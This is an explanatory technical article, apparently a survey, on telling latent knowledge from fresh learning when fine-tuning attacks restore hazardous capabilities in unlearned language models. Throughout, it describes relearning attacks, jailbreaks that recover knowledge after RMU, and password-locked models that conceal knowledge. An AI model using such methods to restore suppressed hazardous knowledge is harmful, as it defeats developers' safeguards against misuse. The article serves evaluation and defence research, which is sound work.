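# Telling Latent Knowledge from Fresh Learning in Fine-Tuning Attacks on Language Models

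## Why recovered answers are ambiguous

A fine-tuning attack on a language model is extra training that someone runs to obtain behaviour the developer tried to prevent, often answering hazardous questions. For example, a developer tries to keep a model from knowing how to make a virus more dangerous, and tests show that the model answers questions on the subject no better than chance. Someone then trains it a little further, and it answers them correctly. The model may have contained the information all along, even though ordinary questions did not draw it out, which researchers call *latent knowledge*. Or it may have learned the answers from the attacker's training text, as a model with no prior knowledge of the subject would, which is *fresh learning*. The score rises in both cases, so a higher score alone does not show which one happened.

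### Training, filtering and unlearning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine those predictions. In *pretraining*, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and computes a *loss*, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. An algorithm shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to the pretrained weights, using a much smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it, for example, to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

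People other than a model's developer can fine-tune it too. Some companies let customers do this through an online service. When a company releases a model with *open weights*, anyone can download its numerical weights, which nobody can then recall, and train them further on any text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) call this the defining challenge of open-weight safety in *Deep Ignorance*.

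A developer who wants a model without certain knowledge can remove the relevant material before pretraining, which is called *data filtering*. The strictest version that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed any document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even their more elaborate pipeline, which adds a trained classifier, used less than 1% of the computation that training took. If the model already exists, however, filtering means pretraining again from the beginning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider that impractical at present dataset sizes.

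The cheaper method is *post-hoc unlearning*, further training of the finished model meant to remove chosen knowledge. It needs a *forget set*, the data whose influence should be removed, and a *retain set*, the data whose influence should stay. In privacy research, both are parts of the original training data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), for instance, taught models 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then tested how well unlearning methods could erase 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. In research on hazardous knowledge, the forget set is a curated sample of the unwanted knowledge and need not match anything in the original training data, as *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) points out. A model may therefore have learned the same facts from documents outside the forget set.

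### Three unlearning methods

*Gradient difference*, which Maini and colleagues credit to Liu and colleagues (2022), turns ordinary training around for the forget set. It minimises

loss = −L(forget) + α · L(retain),

where each L is the usual prediction loss and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. The minus sign pushes the model towards bad predictions on forget-set text while the other term holds its predictions on everything else in place. With α at zero only the push remains, and the method becomes plain gradient ascent. Holding the rest in place is hard. Maini and colleagues saw models begin to produce gibberish after as little as two passes, even with retain data in the loss.

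*RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning) alters a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer produces and passes to the next. It picks one layer and a random direction u, and trains the model so that the layer's activations on every token of forget-set text move towards c · u, where c is a scaling constant, often large. Later layers therefore receive noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up. On retain-set text, RMU penalises any departure from the original activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, where they update only three layers and concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

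*Circuit breaking* is related to RMU. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* to stop models from completing harmful answers under adversarial prompts. RMU steers activations on harmful text towards a random target, whereas circuit breaking penalises their cosine similarity to the original activations until the two are orthogonal. As in RMU, a retain set keeps the model's other activations close to the originals. O'Brien and colleagues later applied circuit breaking to biology text to suppress knowledge.

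All three objectives reward changing what the model outputs or computes when it reads forget-set text. None includes a term for whether the information has left the weights, so a low score after unlearning doesn't show whether the information is gone or still there.

### The WMDP questions

Openly testing for dangerous knowledge would mean publishing dangerous questions and answers. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) avoids this by using questions on related but less sensitive topics. One biology question, for example, asks which animal a study used to assess chronic renal insufficiency. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues had domain experts flag anything sensitive, and two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question.

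They kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. The language model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the private ones, although it comes from only one model and one method. The benchmark is still in use. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a new unlearning method on its biology and cybersecurity questions.

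For each question, the scoring software picks whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next token, so random guessing scores about 25%. By this measure, RMU looked very effective. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues then tried to undo the unlearning. They applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B derives, and fine-tuned the result on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. The cybersecurity score came back, and they concluded that RMU cannot stop fine-tuning from recovering performance. They are right about the score, but the model may have learned the material afresh instead of recovering it. The forget set consisted of GitHub passages that the researchers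 had selected for their relevance to the test. They report no parallel run on a model that had never learned the subject, so it is unclear how much of the regained score such a model would have reached by training on the same passages.

This kind of test, called a *relearning attack*, is still common. *BLADE* (2026) fine-tunes unlearned models for one pass over the forget set itself and treats the change in score as a measure of how much forgotten knowledge came back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) runs much the same attack but also compares the unlearned models with a retrained one. Its own method resisted the attack better than the rivals it tested, but not as well as the retrained model. Deeb and Roger point out that, without such a comparison, the number of training steps or examples it takes to bring knowledge back doesn't show whether unlearning had hidden the knowledge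 or removed it.

### What a score after fine-tuning contains

At least four things contribute to the score: guessing, familiarity with the answer format, latent knowledge that has become accessible, and facts just learned from the fine-tuning text.

Guessing is the easiest to correct for. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses on the rest with success rate g, its expected score is

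s = k + (1 − k) · g.

With four options and no other clues, g is 0.25, and a score of 60% corresponds to k ≈ 0.47. But the correction depends on an accurate value of g, and real questions contain clues that can raise it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. With g = 0.46, the same 60% corresponds to k ≈ 0.26.

Format matters because fine-tuning can teach a model how to take a test without teaching it the subject. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU. They used Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have known the answers because it was released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others, which they say concern different people.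 Accuracy still rose significantly, which they attribute to spurious patterns in the questions.

The scoring method also affects how much knowledge appears to return. When Feng and colleagues attacked unlearned models by fine-tuning and scored them by the most probable letter, accuracy on WMDP biology questions tended to return to its original level. When they scored the same questions by the probability of each answer's full text, accuracy did not recover in the same way, especially for models trained with negative preference optimisation, another unlearning method. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be skill at picking letters. The effect is smaller with cleaner questions. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birth years it had not seen before, and its best score on other people's birth years was 31.2%, a few points above chance.

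Neither guessing nor format can explain every result. Feng and colleagues recount an experiment by Łucki and colleagues (2024) in which a model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology before unlearning and 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning on just five samples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%. Five samples of unrelated text cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, and always picking the longest answer would score about 16 points lower than the fine-tuned model did. It is likely that most of the knowledge was still in the weights and that the fine-tuning only undid whatever had been blocking it. This is *elicitation*, fine-tuning that brings out an ability already present.

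The opposite of eliciting latent knowledge is *teaching*, and how much an attack teaches depends heavily on the training text. The biology forget set that accompanies WMDP includes the scientific papers that the question writers used, so any model that can learn should improve at least a little on the questions after fine-tuning on it. An attack with this text can also elicit and teach at once, since a fact may be latent in the weights and also appear in the training data.

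### Two models at 60%

The interpretation of a recovered score depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose two models of the same size and design take a test of 1,000 four-choice questions with no exploitable patterns. The unlearned model studied the subject in pretraining and then went through an unlearning method. The other is a *never-trained model*, whose training data did not contain the knowledge being tested. Each scores 25%. An evaluator then fine-tunes both on the same text for the same number of steps, and both finish at 60%.

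Suppose the evaluator had looked only at the unlearned model. Its accuracy rose from chance to 60%, which by the formula above means that it answered about 467 questions from knowledge and guessed another 133 correctly. The model could have had all 467 facts in its weights before fine-tuning, learned all of them from the text, or had some and learned the rest. The evaluator would naturally assume the first and report that unlearning had failed.

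If the evaluator had looked only at the never-trained model, they could conclude only that fine-tuning on this text can raise the score of a model that lacks the knowledge to 60%. They could not conclude anything about what another model had stored.

Together, the two results do not support the claim that unlearning failed, because the text alone is enough to produce the whole rise. They also do not prove that the knowledge is gone. The text may happen to cover exactly the facts that the unlearned model had kept, so that the effect of teaching hides the effect of elicitation. The unlearned model may also have reached 60% in 20 steps while the other model needed 2,000. Final scores alone would not reveal either possibility.

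If the never-trained model instead reached only 35%, or about 133 known answers, the unlearned model would know about 333 more answers than its counterpart learned from the text. Latent knowledge would then be the leading explanation for those extra answers. That would still be an inference, and it assumes that the two models learn equally well from the same material. If the never-trained model is a poorer learner, part of the gap comes from that difference and not from memory.

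### What depends on the answer

The distinction matters for judging whether an unlearning method worked. If the attack elicited latent knowledge, the method hid the information rather than removing it, and its designers need a different approach. If the attack taught the model afresh, the method may have removed everything it was meant to, and the score rose because removing past knowledge doesn't stop a model from learning. An evaluator who confuses the two can reject a method that works, and a developer might dismiss a real failure by arguing that the attacker supplied the answers.

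Whether a recovered answer was latent or newly learned determines what an attacker must already have. If the knowledge is still in the model, fine-tuning on a little harmless text may be enough to recover it, so someone with no access to hazardous material could end up with a model that explains it. If the knowledge is gone, the attacker has to supply the hazardous text. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) notes that fine-tuning on harmful data presupposes a malicious user who has such data, so it tries to recover the lost performance with ordinary web text instead. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) separates the cases by fine-tuning on forget-set samples, samples from a closely related field, and irrelevant samples, though its threat model still assumes that the attacker has at least part of the unlearning data.

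The protection this requirement gives depends on the material. It is easy to meet for WMDP biology, where the forget set is a collection of published papers, but would be much harder to meet for unpublished methods or details that few people have. Fresh learning is a smaller worry than latent knowledge, but it still matters because a model that can absorb thousands of papers and answer questions may help someone who has the papers but could not have understood them alone.

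Researchers have found several ways to add the comparison that a relearning attack alone lacks. The most direct is to repeat the original training without the forget set and attack this *retrained reference* in the same way. Deeb and Roger instead give the attacker some of the targeted facts and test on *held-out facts* that can't be guessed from the supplied ones. Another measure is *savings*, the share of training effort that a model saves when it relearns something rather than learning it for the first time. Feng and colleagues propose estimating and limiting how much information an attack puts into the model. Lee and colleagues trained one model to copy the outputs of another that had never seen the forget data, and the copy relearned the forbidden skill much faster than the model it imitated. A *capability-matched control* starts from the same score and the same general ability as the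 unlearned model, so that a difference in learning skill is not mistaken for memory. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, which provides models of a useful size that were never trained on the removed material. Some defences work by making fine-tuning itself go badly, so when relearning is slow, researchers also need to check whether the model can still learn new material at a normal pace.

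## What counts as latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is knowledge that is still in the model's weights, but "in the weights" is hard to define exactly. A database administrator can find a record and delete it, but as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, nobody can cleanly locate a particular piece of information in a model's parameters. A definition of latent knowledge therefore can't depend on locating it in the weights.

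### A definition from information theory

Deeb and Roger base their definition on what would have happened if the answer had been different. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948, which is correct, or 1949. Suppose there were another history in which it dates from 1949 and the training documents give that year. A developer trains a model on the documents from each history and applies the same unlearning method to both. The two sets of weights will differ somewhat because training involves random choices, but if the method removes the answer, nobody could use the difference to work out which history a model came from.

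In symbols, Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after the original training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The I stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the standard formula in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*:

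I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, measured here in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left after seeing X. If two years are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the weights determine the year, no uncertainty is left and the mutual information is 1 bit. If someone who examines the weights can name the right year 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The mutual information is zero only if the weights don't help predict the year.

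A very low score can therefore be a sign that unlearning failed. Suppose an unlearning method pushes the model so hard away from 1948 that it always gives the wrong answer, 1949. In the other history, the same method would have made it always answer 1948. The weights therefore still contain the full bit, and anyone who knows the method can reverse the model's answer to get the right year.

Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real language model, because that would require repeating the training many times in both histories. Deeb and Roger estimate it from accuracy on held-out facts after fine-tuning on other facts. High accuracy means it must be high, but accuracy near chance means only that it is probably low. An unlearning method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass the test without removing any information.

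Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use mutual information to measure how much a model's activations on a text reveal about whether that text was in the forget set. They call the information that the original and unlearned models share "residual knowledge". It shows that the unlearned model still reacts distinctively to forget-set text, but not that it contains the answer to a particular question.

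### Four possible states of a fact

A right answer to an ordinary question can have two different explanations, and so can a wrong one.

| State of the fact | Ordinary answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored and used | Right | The model learned the year 1948 and gives it. |
| Stored but inaccessible | Wrong, or right by luck | The year is in the weights, but something blocks it. |
| Not stored but inferable | Sometimes right | The model never saw the year, but it learned that the organisation turned 50 in 1998. |
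| Absent | Wrong, or right by luck | Nothing in the weights bears on the year. |

Models can have inaccessible knowledge even when nobody has tried to make them unlearn it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open-weight models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. Some scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities. Another used a simple classifier, trained on other questions, to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer was correct.

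The classifier found more knowledge in all three models, by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the model didn't know those facts.

A model can also give a right answer that no training document stated. In one experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document identified the city, but the model could say that it was Paris, and answer questions about its country and food, more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky answers. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models. The researchers think the model probably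 worked out the city during fine-tuning, not when they questioned it. If so, a model can store a fact that it inferred, and the boundary between inferred and stored facts isn't sharp.

This affects data filtering as well as unlearning. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who retrains a model without a particular phone number. The model may still produce that number because of what it has learned about other phone numbers. (They call such general patterns "latent information", which is a different idea from latent knowledge.)

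### Hard cases for the definition

Some facts follow from others that the developer wants to keep. In an example from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, by Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), a developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. If we ignore stepfamilies, those two facts imply the removed fact.

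The developer has not removed the target fact under the mutual-information definition. If Wyatt were not Camila's child, at least one of the other facts would also have been different, and so would the weights. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a stored fact from one that can be inferred. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by applying the definition only to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess.

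Wu and colleagues instead consider a fact deeply unlearned only if it is outside the *deductive closure* of the remaining facts, meaning everything those facts imply under a given set of rules. They tested four unlearning methods on four models, using family relationships and biographical facts about 100 invented people. When asked to deeply unlearn a single fact, the methods either left enough behind to deduce it or lost more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) also finds that facts remain inferable after superficial unlearning, and proposes removing a minimal set of facts so that the target can no longer be deduced. So when an attack brings out a deducible answer, the model may simply have become better at combining permitted facts.

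Skills fit the definition badly because it requires an answer that could have been different, and "can write working code" has no alternative answer. Some parts of the skill do have alternatives, since Python could have used another keyword to define a function, but the ability to break a problem into steps does not. Deeb and Roger accept that their test does not cover capabilities such as coding, where it is hard to find parts that reveal little about one another. Bogen and colleagues see a similar limit in retraining, which can leave out a particular document but cannot target a general pattern such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. For skills, comparing how fast different models learn is often a more practical test.

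Knowledge can also be partial. With four equally likely options, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the weights rule out two options and don't help with the rest, they contain 1 bit, and a model that guessed between the remaining two would score 50%. By the strict definition removal has failed, but it would also have failed if the weights contained a hundredth of a bit, which would rarely matter, so the amount is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. How much is tolerable depends on the fact. Narrowing a thousand candidates to two is almost as good as the answer for someone who can try both. Partial knowledge also makes an attack harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning text needs to supply only what is missing, and the resulting answer is partly latent and partly fresh.

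Finally, a fact may return only after heavy fine-tuning. The content of the training text matters more here than the amount of training. By the *data processing inequality*, computation on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else: for any function t, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). Fine-tuning is a computation on the weights and the attacker's text. If the text adds no information about the answer, even in combination with the weights, then the answer must have come from the weights, whether training took five steps or 50,000. If the text does add information about the answer, the model may have learned the answer from it, and longer training makes that more plausible.

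One could reasonably object that information that takes 50,000 steps to extract is hardly knowledge. Xu and colleagues make a related point about encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but a real reader can use almost none of that information. They therefore define *usable information* with a similar formula that restricts the reader to a limited family of prediction methods. Under this definition, decrypting a message increases its usable information. Similarly, a blocked fact may be useless to someone who can only ask the model questions, but fine-tuning can make it usable.

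### Concealment and erasure

Dingeto (2026) proposes something close to a rival criterion in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, based only on questioning the model. Knowledge counts as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without any change to the weights, and as erased if none can. Concealment covers models that lie when instructed to, models trained to fail unless given a password, and models that have undergone circuit breaking. Dingeto classes RMU and negative preference optimisation as erasure, but accepts that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the knowledge.

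Dingeto supports this division with a probe, a simple test of a model's activations. The model reads a question with its options, and the probe uses the activations at the last token of each option. Dingeto averages the difference between the activations for the right option and the wrong ones, using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. The average is a direction in activation space. On a new question, the probe picks the option whose activations lie furthest in that direction.

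The probe was 93% accurate on a password-locked model and 90% accurate on a circuit-broken one, compared with about 30% on questions the models did not know. When Dingeto applied RMU to Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to its 35% on unknown questions.

This difference between the methods is real, but it is a difference in activations. RMU disrupts activations on forbidden subjects, so a probe that reads them could fail even if the facts were still in the weights. Dingeto acknowledges that the probe cannot tell erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, and that a model can learn to evade the probe.

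RMU also probably doesn't count as erasure, even by Dingeto's own criterion. Deeb and Roger cite work in which hand-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, recovered harmful information from models after RMU. If a prompt can recover the knowledge, it was concealed. In practice, "no prompt works" means that no prompt tried so far has worked, so a new prompt can move a model from erasure to concealment.

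The two criteria can lead to different conclusions about a model that relearns quickly. Suppose no prompt brings out the answers, but a few minutes of fine-tuning does. The knowledge was erased by Dingeto's criterion, whatever text the attacker used, but by Deeb and Roger's, whether it was erased depends on the text. Five unrelated samples were enough in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. Quick relearning would have been weaker evidence if the text had contained the answers, because the model might have lost the facts but kept vocabulary and background knowledge that made them easier to learn.

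Dingeto's criterion makes sense when a company keeps its model's weights private and users can only send prompts. It offers little reassurance when an attacker can fine-tune the model, because it does not cover fine-tuning. Knowledge that counts as erased under this criterion can still be latent.

### Lost performance without lost knowledge

When a network trains on something new, it often gets worse at older tasks. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that this can happen even when the new training has not overwritten the old knowledge. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

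They then fine-tuned the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100%, whereas a model without the knowledge should have scored close to zero. When they repeated the procedure at the end of the new training, the model still reached 96%. They call this *spurious forgetting*, and they think the model had mostly lost its ability to apply its knowledge to the task rather than the knowledge itself.

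Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that old facts can even come back without any training on old questions. They pretrained a small language model on two groups of 2,000 invented people, with the possible answers, such as birthplaces and employers, split in half between the groups. Then they fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of the first group's facts, but for 86% of that group's facts it still ranked the right answer above every other answer in the first group's half.

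The collapse happened because fine-tuning had moved the activations for all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers, while barely changing the differences between them. When the researchers subtracted this common shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared. The slow decline, which was a real loss, remained because it came from separate changes to individual facts.

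They saw a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. After fine-tuning on facts about real products, it lost facts it had known, and further training did not bring them back. Removing one direction from each weight update restored most of them, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The researchers needed the original weights to calculate the edit, so this recovery is weaker evidence than the one in the small model, where the only new input was text about other people.

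That recovery is also a problem for Dingeto's criterion. If no prompt could have brought out the facts at the lowest point, they would count as erased, even though they later returned during training on text that never mentioned them. The more natural interpretation is that they were in the weights throughout.

These experiments concern accidental forgetting. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies deliberate unlearning in two-layer networks, where researchers can inspect the weights directly to see whether a method has removed a concept or only stopped the network from expressing it. Large language models are too hard to interpret this way, so researchers usually have to compare their behaviour with that of another model.

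## Retraining without the data as the reference point

To remove certain data from a model, a developer can always discard the model and repeat the original training without that data. This is slow and expensive, but researchers widely treat the resulting model, called the retrained reference, as the gold standard for unlearning.

### Exact unlearning

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. A definition of perfect unlearning therefore has to compare the range of models that each procedure can produce. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning method. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call a method *exact* if, for every forget set,

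U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D \ F),

where D \ F is the training data without the forget set. Retraining meets this definition automatically.

A looser version allows a small difference. For every set O of possible models, it requires

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ O] + δ,

and the same with the two procedures swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Nobody can check this directly for a large network, because it would mean comparing distributions over millions or billions of weights. Researchers compare what the models do instead.

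Some methods achieve exact unlearning without repeating all the training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) describes SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only the model that was trained on the deleted example. Another method saves copies of the model during training, returns to one that the forget set had not yet influenced, and continues training without the forget set. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) points out that this can take as much computation as starting again if the forget set includes an example from the first batch. Neither method would help much with hazardous knowledge scattered across a web-scale dataset, since almost every part of the data would contain some of it.

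*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights. The weights alone therefore don't prove which data a model trained on, even if they are close to those of a model that never saw the data to be unlearned. A developer who claims to have unlearned something also needs evidence of the procedure.

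### Why the retrained model is the standard

The retrained reference model starts from random weights and trains only on the retain set. The random weights contain no information about the forget set, and by the data processing inequality, training cannot add information that is not in the training data. Any information the model has about a forget-set answer must therefore come from the retain set.

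If an attacker fine-tunes the reference model and its score on the forget set rises, the gain comes from fresh learning, inference or better test-taking, not recovered memory. The unlearned model has the same design and has trained on the same retain set, so it should learn about as much from the same attack. As in the earlier example of two models at 60%, a larger gain than the reference's points to latent knowledge, but an equal gain doesn't rule it out.

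The reference model may still score well on the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) gives the example of a forget set of two circles and a star, taken from a dataset with many other circles but few other stars. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, but not the star. An unlearned model should therefore match the reference model's score, which may be far above zero.

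How far the two differ depends on how much the original model had to memorise. Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure from Feldman (2020), the *memorisation score* of a training example x with label y:

mem(x) = Pr[model trained with x answers y] − Pr[model trained without x answers y].

A picture of a cat mislabelled "chair" has a score of 0.93 if 95% of models trained with it answer "chair" and only 2% of models trained without it do. An ordinary picture of a cat would score close to zero, because models trained without it can learn the same thing from other cat pictures.

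This standard is more lenient than Deeb and Roger's mutual-information definition. If a retrained model can infer a removed fact from the retain set, removal is incomplete by their definition, even though the unlearning was exact.

The guarantee also covers only the retrained model. Wu, Pang and Liu (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extracted removed data from exactly unlearned language models by using the original model to guide the retrained one. This matters for open-weight models because people who downloaded the original still have it.

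### Relearning in image classifiers

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, turned the argument into a criterion for relearning attacks. The attacker fine-tunes a model on the retain set and some of the forget set, and the evaluator measures accuracy on the held-out part of the forget set. An unlearned model passes if

accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack ≤ accuracy of the retrained reference after the same attack.

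They tested this on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. The forget set was a definite list of images, and accuracy was easy to measure. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes. Most experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 of the 5,000 "airplane" images in CIFAR-10. The attacker had the whole retain set and 0, 10 or 100 of the forget-set images, and usually fine-tuned for 10 passes.

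When the researchers picked typical airplanes, the retrained reference recognised essentially all of them without having seen them, so there was nothing for an attack to recover. Randomly chosen airplanes gave nearly the same result, because most are typical. The researchers therefore concentrated on atypical airplanes, which a model rarely gets right unless it has trained on them. The reference scored just under 50% on these.

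Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forget set to about the same level as the reference model's. They included circuit breaking, random relabelling (which trains the model on wrong labels) and SCRUB (which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from what they used to be). But fine-tuning these models on the retain set, which contains no forget-set images, raised their accuracy on the forget set to nearly 100%. The reference model's accuracy stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

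This is unusually strong evidence of latent knowledge. The attack data contained none of the test images, and the reference model had already trained on all of that data. If training on the retain set were enough to recognise the atypical airplanes, the reference model would have recognised them too. The other 50 points must have come from what the original training on the forget set left in the weights.

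Giving the attacker some forget-set images raised the reference model's accuracy slightly, as fresh learning should. The researchers also tried a forget set of 500 atypical images from all ten classes. The reference model did not improve on these even with extra images, since learning one atypical image helps little in classifying another, but many unlearned models again reached nearly 100% accuracy. The researchers found the same split between vulnerable and resistant methods on CIFAR-100 and on the larger ResNet-34. TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, had worked on language models but added no resistance to the models they applied it to.

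Another attack on a SCRUB model used test images, which the model had never trained on, in place of the retain set. The model recovered less than it did with the retain set, especially when the attacker had few or no forget-set images. General practice at classifying images therefore doesn't explain the whole recovery, and seeing the original training images again seems to help restore the old state. An attacker without the developer's training data might recover less than the main experiment suggests.

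### Distance in weight space

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods had barely changed the network. They measured the straight-line distance between the weights before and after unlearning and found it small for SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabelling. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better.

They also mixed the original weights θ₀ with the unlearned weights θ₁ in different proportions,

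θ(a) = (1 − a) · θ₀ + a · θ₁,

and measured accuracy as a went from 0 to 1. Between the original model and the retrained reference, the mixtures performed badly, so the two solutions were separated by a region of high loss. There was no such barrier between the original and the SCRUB model. SCRUB appears to have made a small adjustment to the old solution, which fine-tuning could easily reverse.

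To test the idea, the researchers designed methods that deliberately move the weights. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third method created a high-loss barrier, as intended, but it moved the weights less and was less effective on CIFAR-10, so distance seems to predict resistance to relearning better than a barrier does.

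Distance between weights is still only a clue that knowledge was removed, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the network's behaviour. A developer could therefore change a model's weights a lot without removing any knowledge. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, so some of their resistance may come from general damage to the model.

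### Cost and variation between runs

Siddiqui and colleagues could train a classifier in about three hours on one graphics card, but most researchers cannot repeat the pretraining of a large language model for each forget set. Since the retrained model is needed only to evaluate a method, not every time someone uses it, researchers could test the method on a small model and then apply it to a large one. This assumes that the method works the same way at both sizes. When Siddiqui and colleagues moved from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 without adjusting the settings, the ranking of the methods changed.

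Random variation increases the compute needed, because one retrained model is only one sample from the distribution in the definition. *AI Engram* (2026) compares retrained models with one another and uses their imperfect similarity as a realistic ceiling for how closely an unlearned model can match a retrained one. Georgiev and colleagues compare the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones.

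The original model also depends on its random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and this may matter more. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers from 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on each classifier. Results typically varied more between original models than between retrained references. Many researchers nonetheless run unlearning several times on one original model and average the results.

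The mathematics shows why that isn't enough. If researchers train I original models and unlearn each one J times, the variance of their average result is

(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J),

where σ²_train is the variance due to training and σ²_unlearn the variance due to unlearning. A larger J shrinks only the second term. For UNSIR, one of the methods they tested, the average estimates for forget-set accuracy were about 38.6 and 22.9. Ten unlearning runs on one original model would give a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points, but one run on each of ten original models would give about 2.5. A deterministic method gives the same result every time it starts from the same model, so repeating it achieves nothing. For one such method, the training variance was about 455, a standard deviation of 21 points.

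The number of reference models an evaluator needs depends on the size of the effect. A 50-point gap that recurs across methods and datasets, as in the Siddiqui study, is unlikely to be due to chance, but a three-point gap between one unlearned model and one reference model could easily be noise.

### Forget sets that stand for knowledge

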